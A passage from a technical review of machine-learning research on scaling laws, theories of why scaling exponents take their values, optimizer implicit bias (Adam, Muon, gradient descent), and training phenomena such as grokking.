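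*Results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens.*

Switching the architecture changed the test loss by at most 0.16, while replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raised it by more than 0.7 at almost the same average loss on general text. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Model size and context length (how much text the network processes at once) had almost no effect on the curve, and the tokenizer had only a small effect.

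The result for optimizers is based only on AdamW runs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. They also tried Adam, but excluded those runs because most failed to converge. They did not test Muon or any other matrix-based optimizer, so changing the optimizer could still move the curve.

Architecture can matter too, as the MLP-Mixer's low test scores suggest, although those came after further training on the test tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention that using the same weights to read and predict tokens, or adding layers during training, may also be exceptions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the general rule, finding that models with equal loss had similar abilities even with randomized architectures, as long as the pretraining data mixture stayed the same.

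Predicting accuracy is harder than predicting test loss. Mamba's loss on one difficult set of science questions followed the shifted power law even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend.

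### Model-generated data

Training on text generated by other models can also change the curve. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) describes model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output, as a shift in scaling laws. Bansal and colleagues saw such a shift in translation, where machine-generated source sentences lowered the data exponent.

In the linear setting that Dohmatob analyzes, suppose a teacher with slightly wrong weights produces the training answers, while the correct weights determine the test answers. More data brings the student closer to the teacher, so its squared error levels off at the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The loss curve looks normal until the error approaches this floor, so small experiments could easily miss the problem.

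Mixing in real data lowers the loss floor. If a share p of the answers is real, a student that minimizes squared error ends at a weighted average of the correct and flawed weights, and the floor falls to (1 − p)² of its original height. If half the answers are real, a quarter of the floor remains, and the floor disappears only as the real share approaches 100%. A large language model might do better if generated text is recognizably different from real text, because it could then learn both patterns without averaging them.

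Dohmatob shows that pruning can also reduce the damage by keeping easy examples, which are those far from the boundary of a separate scoring rule, provided the rule is reliable. Paraphrasing real documents may be safer than generating text from scratch. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained either on paraphrases or on repeated passes over the same data. On each benchmark, both groups fell on the same curve relating validation loss to performance.

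## Why scaling exponents take the values they do

Changing the recipe sometimes changes a scaling exponent and sometimes only the coefficient, so predicting the effect of an untested recipe requires a theory of what determines the exponent. Some theories derive exponents from statistics of the training data. Others derive them from mechanisms that almost all large language models share. Under these theories, a new recipe changes the exponent only if it removes one of those mechanisms.

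### Exponents inherited from the data

The older accounts assume some structure in the data and derive a power law for the loss from it. If examples lie near a d-dimensional surface and a network divides that surface into N patches, each patch has a width proportional to N^(-1/d), so the error falls more slowly with N when d is larger. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, learn the directions with the most variance first, and their exponent depends on how quickly the variance falls across directions. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns discrete skills, or quanta, in order of how often text requires them. If the i-th skill has a frequency proportional to i^-(1+s), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^-s. When s is 0.5, the model must learn four times as many skills to halve that loss.

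Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues go further in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, where they calculate the data exponent of a language model from measurements of its training text. Their argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look. With symbols changed to fit the loss formula, it has four steps:

1. Some tokens occur n positions apart more often than chance would produce. The strength of the strongest such correlation falls with distance as n^(-r).
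2. An estimate of these correlations from D training tokens has a sampling error proportional to D^(-1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds this error, so the usable context grows as D^(1/(2r)).
3. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(-h).
4. A model that makes good use of its usable context therefore has a reducible loss proportional to D^(-h/(2r)).

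The data exponent β is then h/(2r), which the paper writes as γ/(2β).

| Corpus | h (entropy) | r (correlation) | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

*Measurements from Cagnetta and colleagues.*

On TinyStories, these values mean that doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text and removes 20% of the reducible loss.

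Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each corpus. The loss fell at about the predicted rate on both corpora, although they had fitted no parameters to the learning curves. They also measured the loss separately for predictions from each context length n. The resulting learning curves differ widely, but dividing the amount of data by n^(2r) and multiplying the loss by n^h makes them nearly coincide.

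Nobody can count every long context in a corpus, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the entropies from the losses of trained models, which may make the method circular. However, two kinds of transformer, the state-space model Mamba and a model that looks up sequences in the corpus all gave consistent estimates, which suggests that h is a property of the text. A more serious limit is that the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

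### Exponents from shared mechanisms

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same exponents, and that data and architecture mostly affect the coefficients. They split the model-size term of the standard formula into width w, the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and depth ℓ, the number of layers:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

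Each of the three exponents has its own explanation. The exponent for data follows from the exponent for training time, because a model that reads each text once sees new data at every step.

Softmax accounts for the one third. It converts a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The correct probabilities are often peaked, with most of the weight on a few tokens, and softmax produces a peaked distribution only from widely spread scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analyze a single layer that learns from a teacher with very large scores. Let s be the typical size of the learner's scores. In most contexts the learner soon clearly favors the right token, but in a share of them proportional to 1/s, the top two scores are still too close to separate.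 These contexts dominate the loss, which is therefore proportional to 1/s and has a slope proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent increases s in proportion to the slope, so

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(-1/3)

where t is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Training for eight times as long doubles the scores and halves the loss. Token frequencies do not appear in the derivation, and Lee and colleagues found the same exponent for every well-tuned optimizer in a similar one-layer model.

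In Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, the scores grew roughly as t^(1/3) and then stopped, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later drop in loss to weights that change direction instead of size. They saw this in their one-layer model when they added weight decay, but have not derived it.

The width exponent comes from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Models have to do this because they represent tens of thousands of tokens and many more concepts using at most a few thousand values, and a space of w dimensions has room for only w directions at right angles to each other. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly activates others. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between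 any two is about 1/w. For 50,000 features, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of features, using weight decay to control superposition. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/w whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The exponent changed only when the frequencies fell faster than about i^(-1.5). Token frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as i^(-1). With high weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features, and the exponent depended on the frequencies, as in the theory of quanta. In four families of open language models, the squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/w, and the fitted width exponent for the loss was 0.91.

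But limited width does not always produce a universal exponent. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model that predicts each token from the previous one through a narrow layer of width w. If the frequency of the i-th most common token falls as i^(-z), with z above 1, their equations give an error that falls as w^-(z−1), so the exponent depends on the text. They measured z at about 0.94 in two corpora. When z is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, the error hardly falls until the width is comparable to the vocabulary size. Their predicted curves closely match experiments on real text. But their model represents tokens by fixed random directions, whereas the networks of Liu, Liu and Gore learn their own.

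The depth exponent may come from averaging. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that most middle layers in Pythia models change a token's representation by small, similar amounts, and that the directions of successive changes are only weakly related. This would happen if many layers made separate, noisy estimates of the same quantity. The squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates is proportional to 1/ℓ. In a toy network that instead learned to follow a smooth path in small steps, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ³ once training had converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the pattern in real models.

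Whether this averaging occurs depends on the kind of attention, at least in the small transformers that Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained for *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*. The task was to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. With standard softmax attention, which can concentrate on a few positions, the reducible loss fell approximately as 1/ℓ however the variance was distributed across directions in the data. Linear attention omits the softmax and cannot concentrate like this, and its loss stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier task with a single matching example, the loss with linear attention did fall as a power of depth, but the exponent depended on the data.

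The three exponents together determine the compute exponent. A transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters, and at the best shape w and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss from limited size falls as N^(-1/3), which gives α = 1/3. Since β is also 1/3, the compute exponent γ = αβ/(α+β) is 1/6.

### Fits to published models

Liu and Gore tested these predictions on Pythia, on the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and on Farseer, another family of models trained to study scaling.

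| Model family | Resource | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

*Fits from Liu and Gore in which the exponents were free to vary.*

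The agreement is good, though Chinchilla's width exponent and Farseer's size exponent are two to three standard errors too low. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs (of 245) with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs (of 404) with the highest loss, because they expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models. The loss at the best split of compute also followed C^(-1/6) closely in both families.

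All three families are dense transformers with softmax outputs, so the fits show only that the exponents are similar within one kind of recipe. Other measurements disagree even within that recipe. For transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found a compute exponent of only 0.093, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found one of only 0.111. However, the first team's networks may have been too small for the law to apply, and both values depend on the irreducible loss that each team subtracted.

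### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. They generated sequences by random walks on a graph, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighboring node. The graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed connections, so most nodes had similar numbers of neighbors, and correlations along a walk faded exponentially. The losses of two-layer transformers that predicted the next node still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted to the same losses had 7 times the squared error of the power laws for model size and 24 times for data.

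This rules out the claim that every scaling law inherits its form from a power law in the data. It does not refute Cagnetta and colleagues' theory of natural text, because a model of a random walk gains nothing from looking further back than the current node. The power law in this case must therefore reflect how quickly the model learns the probabilities of each step.

The experiments are also evidence against fully universal exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. A bigram model, which chooses each token using only the previous one, generated the simplest dataset, and small transformers generated the next two.

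| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer's output | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer's output | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text, standard parameterization | 0.35 | 0.51 |

*Average exponents from Barkeshli and colleagues. The first four rows use maximal update parameterization.*

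The data exponent stayed near 0.5 for all the text. A shared mechanism would predict this consistency, though the value is higher than one third. The size exponent fell by about half between the bigram model's output and the two-layer transformer's output.

The training recipe may also affect scaling exponents. Maximal update parameterization scales the initial weights and learning rates so that features change by similar amounts at any width. On web text, it gave a model-size exponent of about 0.5 instead of 0.35, a much larger change than any reliable difference between optimizers. But those runs also used shorter contexts and smaller batches, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

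### Separating the two explanations

For the same text, the theories predict quite different gains from more data. When the dataset grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.141 leaves 52% of the reducible loss, 0.185 leaves 43%, and one third leaves 22%.

Liu and Gore suggest that both explanations can be right at different stages. Early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the exponent would depend on the data, and later it would depend on the softmax mechanism. But a model that reads D tokens once has no more information than one that trains on them to convergence. If limited data limits the loss to falling as D^(-0.14), the loss cannot keep falling as D^(-1/3) in longer training runs on new text. Either the law from text statistics becomes steeper on larger datasets, or the one-third law eventually stops holding.

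Some of the disagreement may come from how the irreducible loss, E, is handled. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted value of E, while Cagnetta and colleagues' comparison of context lengths rescales the whole loss. If the loss L follows E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of data, its apparent exponent without subtracting E is β(L − E)/L. When β is one third and half of the loss is reducible, the apparent exponent is 0.17, about midway between the predictions for TinyStories and WikiText. The two laws could therefore be hard to distinguish over a short range of data.

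A better test would use one recipe to train models on several corpora with very different values of h/(2r). The two existing corpora are too similar, since their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times the combined standard error. Other natural texts may not widen the range much. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier words fades with an exponent close to 1 in all ten corpora it covers, with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This exponent is not r, but if r varies as little, the corpora would have to differ mainly in h.

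Artificial languages would allow a sharper test, because experimenters can set the two exponents independently and calculate the irreducible loss instead of fitting it. Suppose h/(2r) is 0.1 in one language and 0.3 in another. After a hundredfold increase in data, the theory based on text statistics predicts that 63% of the reducible loss remains in the first and 25% in the second. Liu and Gore's hypothesis predicts 22% in both, as long as the next-token probabilities are peaked.

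Existing comparisons give mixed evidence on whether the exponent depends on the data. Filtering the data barely changed the exponent, but in translation, using machine-generated source sentences lowered it. That drop favors a data-based explanation, although a higher loss floor could also make the curve look less steep.

### Recipes that would break each explanation

Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model quickly learns to use whatever context its data makes usable. They say this assumption depends on the architecture, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count short sequences, which would then have lower exponents. They suggest that many deep architectures, perhaps including state-space models, have the same exponent as transformers. A new optimizer would also leave the exponent unchanged, as long as learning within the usable context stayed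 fast.

A recipe could also improve on the predicted exponent if it let the network find structure before correlations between pairs of tokens are detectable. Convolutional networks do this on some artificial languages with nested phrases, because they apply what they learn at one position to all other positions. Nobody has shown this for natural language.

Liu and Gore's exponents depend on other parts of the recipe:

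| Recipe change | Mechanism affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output that avoids probabilities over the whole vocabulary | Softmax with peaked targets | Different time exponent |
| Optimizer that improves on the path of gradient descent | Slow growth of the scores | Possibly a higher time exponent |
| Weight decay strong enough to suppress superposition | Overlapping features | Width exponent set by feature frequencies |
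| Linear attention | Averaging over layers | Depth exponent set by the data, or no gain from depth |
| Layers that build on each other's results | Averaging over layers | Possibly a higher depth exponent |

Most optimizer changes would not affect the scaling exponent. Liu and Gore expect Muon to change only the coefficient, which agrees with most of the evidence from language models.

Raising the time exponent would help more than raising the depth exponent. If a new architecture raised the depth exponent from 1 to 3, the best shape would give a size exponent of 3/7, and the compute exponent would rise only from 0.167 to 0.188. If the old and new recipes were equally good at some budget, then at a thousand times that budget the old recipe would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new one. Raising the time exponent from one third to 1 would instead lift the compute exponent to 0.25,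 and the old recipe would need 32 times as much compute.

A time exponent near 1 has appeared in at least one toy model. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small network learned to reproduce a teacher's outputs using a squared-error objective and no softmax. Without superposition, the exponent depended on the data and could be as low as 0.09, but with superposition it was about 1 for every data distribution they tried. The power law held only in the middle of training, after which the network's limited width stopped further progress. Liu and Gore cite this result as preliminary evidence that other sets of fixed exponents exist.

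## How the optimizer decides which solution is learned

Many functions can fit the same training data, and an optimizer's implicit bias affects which one the network learns. A new optimizer can therefore produce a different model even if it leaves the scaling exponent unchanged.

### More weights than constraints

In a linear model, each training example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the solutions generally form a 900-dimensional set, and the training loss is zero everywhere in it. Deep networks are nonlinear, but those with far more weights than examples usually have many perfect fits too.

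In the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent and Adam reached different perfect fits. With the inputs swapped to 2 and 1, the perfect fits are the points on the line 2w1 + w2 = 5. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves straight in that direction and meets the line at (2, 1). It meets the line at a right angle, so (2, 1) is the perfect fit closest to zero, which means it has the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Gradient descent finds this solution even though the loss has no penalty on large weights.

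Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each slope, stops at (5/3, 5/3). No other perfect fit has a smaller largest weight. On a new input of (0, 3), gradient descent's solution predicts 3 and sign descent's predicts 5. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

Muon would reach the same solution as gradient descent here. A model with one output has a weight matrix with one row and therefore one singular value, so Muon changes the length of the step but not its direction. The solution also depends on the starting point. From (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (1.8, 1.4) and predicts 4.2.

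### Margins in classification

Classification needs a different analysis because the loss has no minimum. A linear classifier, like the perceptron, labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum. Once it labels every training example correctly, doubling all the weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the meaningful outcome of training is then the direction of the weights.

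The margin used in data pruning applied to single examples. A whole classifier's margin is the margin of its hardest training example, divided by the size of the weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved that if some linear classifier labels every example correctly, gradient descent tends towards the largest possible margin, with the size of the weights measured by the Euclidean norm. The starting point makes no difference, unlike in the two-weight example, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the learning rate doesn't either, as long as it is small.

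Adam and Muon also maximize a margin, but with different measures of weight size. For Adam, size is the l-infinity norm, the largest absolute value of any weight. For Muon, it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch an input. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1) with the label +1. Gradient descent's weights grow along (2, 1) and Adam's along (1, 1). On the new input (1, −1.5), gradient descent's weights give a positive total and Adam's give a negative one, so the two classifiers assign opposite labels even though both fit the training data perfectly.

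Researchers first proved the results for Adam and Muon in linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended them to smooth homogeneous networks, which include some deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number, as in some simple stacks of layers without biases. Gronich and Vardi also analyzed training that uses Muon for some weights and Adam for the rest, as language-model recipes do, and found that this training maximizes a margin based on a hybrid of the two optimizers' norms.

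These theorems require conditions that practical training does not meet. Gronich and Vardi study classification into two classes, with gradients computed on the whole dataset, infinitely small steps, and a learning rate that decays while training continues forever. They assume that the direction of the weights converges, and prove only that the limiting direction meets the local conditions for a maximum margin, so other weights may give a larger margin.

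Small details of the optimizer can also change which solution is learned. Adam normally adds a tiny constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis that kept this constant found that Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually shrink until the constant dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible in real training runs.

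Language models depart even further from the theory's assumptions. Their normalization layers generally make them non-homogeneous, and weight decay limits the growth of their weights. Their loss also never approaches zero, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The margin results show that different optimizers favor different solutions, but they do not predict which function a language model will learn.

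### Low-rank solutions and Adam's coordinates

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared nine optimizers on a problem with a known answer. The task was to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, so every row is a combination of the same three patterns. There were 462 measurements to determine 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent starting from small weights tends to find low-rank solutions, which helps in this task.

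All nine optimizers fitted the measurements almost perfectly, but their recovery errors differed. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scaling factor had recovery errors of at most 0.31 in every run. The five methods that rescale weights separately, including ordinary Adam, had errors of at least 0.34. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of learning rates. Gradually replacing Adam's separate scaling factors with a shared one lowered the error from 0.57 to 0.20, which is good evidence that the separate scaling causes the difference.

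The same property affects transformers. Attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the network's function unchanged. Gradient descent trains the original and the rotated copy in the same way. Adam works on individual entries, which the rotation changes, so its two copies diverge from the first step. By the end of training on the same data, their query-key products differed by 56%.

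The division into two groups has exceptions that depend on the learning rate. Muon recovered the hidden matrix poorly at the learning rate that fitted the measurements fastest, and a sign-based method recovered it almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed slowly enough.

### Simple features first

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, often finds simple solutions even when more complex ones fit equally well. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on points in three clusters. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. Gradient descent learned a straight vertical boundary, which depends only on the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that depends on both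 coordinates and is closer to the best possible one.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network, using a simplified loss and sign descent in place of Adam. They also trained networks on six datasets with spurious features, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere, such as the background in photographs of birds. Adam did better than SGD on all six, apparently because it relied less on the simplest feature.

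Simplicity bias can also help, as Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, and a pattern a quarter as strong takes four times as long. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger one. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the label. When tested on images without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the pixel had been faint, but worse if it had been bright. SGD favors the strongest feature, so whether its bias helps depends on the data.

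In another experiment, networks translated seven input formats into seven output formats but were trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also handled the unseen pairings, while the Muon network had memorized the training pairings. A small transformer showed a similar contrast on number sequences.

Muon's lack of a simplicity bias may depend on batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that random noise can restore the preference for strong patterns. Suppose the true slopes along two directions are 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, Muon takes equal steps along both. If small batches add noise with a standard deviation of 1, each measured slope often has the wrong sign. The average step is then 0.08 along the first direction and 0.16 along the second, which is roughly proportional to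 the slope, as in gradient descent.

The effect varies across real networks. On ImageNet, Jacobs and Burkholz found that the effective rank of the attention weights, roughly the number of directions they use, rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Dragutinović and colleagues also used random batches in the translation task, but the noise did not keep simplified Muon from failing.

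Most of these experiments compare Muon or Adam with SGD, which trains transformers poorly. For language models, the practical choice is between AdamW and Muon, and AdamW may already lack much of SGD's simplicity bias.

### Different representations at equal loss

When two models differ in loss, their other differences could reflect how well each was trained. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, therefore looked for differences that remain at equal loss. They trained language models of about 160 million parameters with feed-forward layers of different widths, and measured how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation in those layers. For rare tokens, their fits imply that doubling the width multiplies the number of these directions by about 2.0 under Muon and 1.4 under AdamW.

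The comparison at equal loss used Dion, a relative of Muon that can restrict its updates to a few directions. AdamW needed 12,000 steps to match the loss that Dion reached in 6,000. The number of directions grew with width to the power 0.50 under Dion and 0.03 under AdamW, so extra width added almost no directions under AdamW.

However, AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after 6,000 steps. More than half of the gap at equal loss appeared during AdamW's extra training, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of longer training. Learning rates are a less likely explanation, because Muon's lowest exponent for rare tokens was higher than AdamW's highest across the range that Jha and Reagen tried.

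*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared small networks at equal training loss. Most differences between networks trained at different learning rates disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate mainly changes how far training has progressed. The strength of Adam's rescaling still affected which weights received the largest updates. On a set of small photographs, stronger rescaling lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, an increase that the average loss would not show.

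### Rare facts, robustness and forgetting

Muon's equal steps should help a model learn facts that appear rarely in the training data, because those facts produce weak gradients. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) confirms this on a question-answering task, where Muon matched Adam on common facts and did much better on rare ones.

Muon may also produce more robust models. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested two image classifiers and two language models on corrupted inputs, such as blurred photographs and text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result in all four. Its language models also did better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. But Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget, and Muon usually reaches a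 lower loss than other optimizers when budgets are equal, so some of the advantage may come from this lower loss. They prove an advantage at equal loss only for a one-layer model.

The results change when forgetting counts too. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* measures both how well a model learns a new task and how much its loss on the original text rises. Muon models had lower loss before fine-tuning at every budget, but with enough pretraining data, AdamW models balanced learning and forgetting better. On mathematical questions, AdamW began to do better at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 for models with 600 million.

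Pretraining loss cannot explain this reversal, because the models with lower loss did worse. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs a model's scores for possible next tokens, and a prediction stays correct if the correct token's score is far above the others relative to their spread. By this measure, Muon's predictions were more robust at small data budgets and AdamW's at large ones. If the trend with model size continued, AdamW would be the better choice for fine-tuning large models, but the experiments stop at 600 million parameters.

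Forgetting also depends on the fine-tuning optimizer. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report the best balance between learning the new task and forgetting when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. The larger study of forgetting found the same for models pretrained with AdamW, but no consistently best optimizer for those pretrained with Muon. A new pretraining optimizer could therefore make an established fine-tuning recipe work less well.

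### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they find as well as for speed. Neural networks have many minima, so optimizers can differ in which solution they reach. If they all reached the same minimum, only speed would matter. The paper adds that an architecture's theoretical abilities can be misleading, because a network may be able to represent a function that its optimizer never finds.

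In one experiment, small networks trained with Shampoo on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, forgot less than those trained with AdamW or SGD, and their representations used fewer directions. Muon also works on whole matrices, but it usually leads to representations that use more directions, so an optimizer's general type is a poor guide to the solutions it will find.

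There is also evidence that tuning removes many of the differences between optimizers. On financial time series, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that optimizers perform statistically indistinguishably when each is tuned separately. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that tuning AdamW narrows Muon's advantage when models learn to carry out tasks, and that matching the size of the two optimizers' updates removes it. Data can also matter more than optimizer settings. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the choice of pretraining data shifted loss curves far more than AdamW's settings did.

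These results mainly concern average performance, and models with the same average performance can still have learned different functions. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Muon still evened out the singular values after its performance advantage had disappeared. The strongest evidence that the optimizer has a lasting effect on behavior comes from the forgetting experiments and the translation task, but both used models far smaller than current ones.

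### Theories that assume gradient descent

Several explanations of why neural networks generalize (do well on new data) come from analyses of gradient descent or SGD.

| Explanation | Derived for | Adam or Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers approach the largest Euclidean margin | Gradient descent | Both maximize margins in other norms |
| Networks learn strong patterns before weak ones | Gradient descent from small weights | Simplified Muon learns them together, unless noise restores the order |
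| Training finds low-rank matrices | Gradient descent from small weights | Adam loses most of this bias, while Muon can keep it |
| Large networks have good solutions with small weights near the starting point | Gradient descent from small weights | The nearest solution depends on how the optimizer measures distance |
| Noise keeps training out of narrow minima, where small weight changes raise the loss sharply | SGD | Noise also changes Muon's average step |

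Pascanu and colleagues point out that the fourth explanation would fail for an optimizer that takes very large steps or does not search locally, since nothing would make such an optimizer stop at a nearby solution. Dragutinović and colleagues note that earlier theory on the order in which networks learn patterns covered many architectures but always assumed gradient descent.

Networks trained with Adam or Muon generalize well, even though some of the explanations based on gradient descent's biases do not apply to these optimizers. Those biases therefore cannot be the only reason deep networks generalize, and an optimizer without them would not necessarily produce worse models.

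## Training phenomena that depend on weight decay, initialization and learning rate

What a network learns also depends on other training settings, especially weight decay, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate. Five well-known phenomena appear or disappear when these settings change, so each is partly a result of the training recipe. Researchers found most of them in small networks trained on simple tasks, and have observed only some in language models.

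### Grokking

Grokking is sudden generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They trained it on half of all possible equations and represented each number as an unrelated symbol. The network got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to get them right.

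That run used Adam without weight decay to show how late generalization can start. On another task, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes. The learning rate also had to stay within a range of about a factor of ten.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the Euclidean norm of the weights. Training loss can be low at any sufficiently large norm, because large weights offer many ways to memorize. Test loss is low only near a particular norm, w_c. A network that starts with larger weights than this quickly finds a nearby solution that memorizes the data, and then weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If the norm starts at w_0 and decays at rate γ, it reaches w_c after a time

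t = ln(w_0/w_c)/γ

Cutting the weight decay to a tenth makes the delay ten times longer, and raising the norm from twice the right value to four times doubles the delay.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another. With initial weights at twice the standard size, it did not generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little and generalized quickly with a lot. At half the standard size, it always generalized quickly. They also produced a weaker form of grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by enlarging the initial weights and using only a small part of the training data. Grokking occurs on arithmetic without enlarged initial weights, because memorizing the 9,409 separate answers in the table for addition modulo 97 takes much larger weights than learning the general rule.

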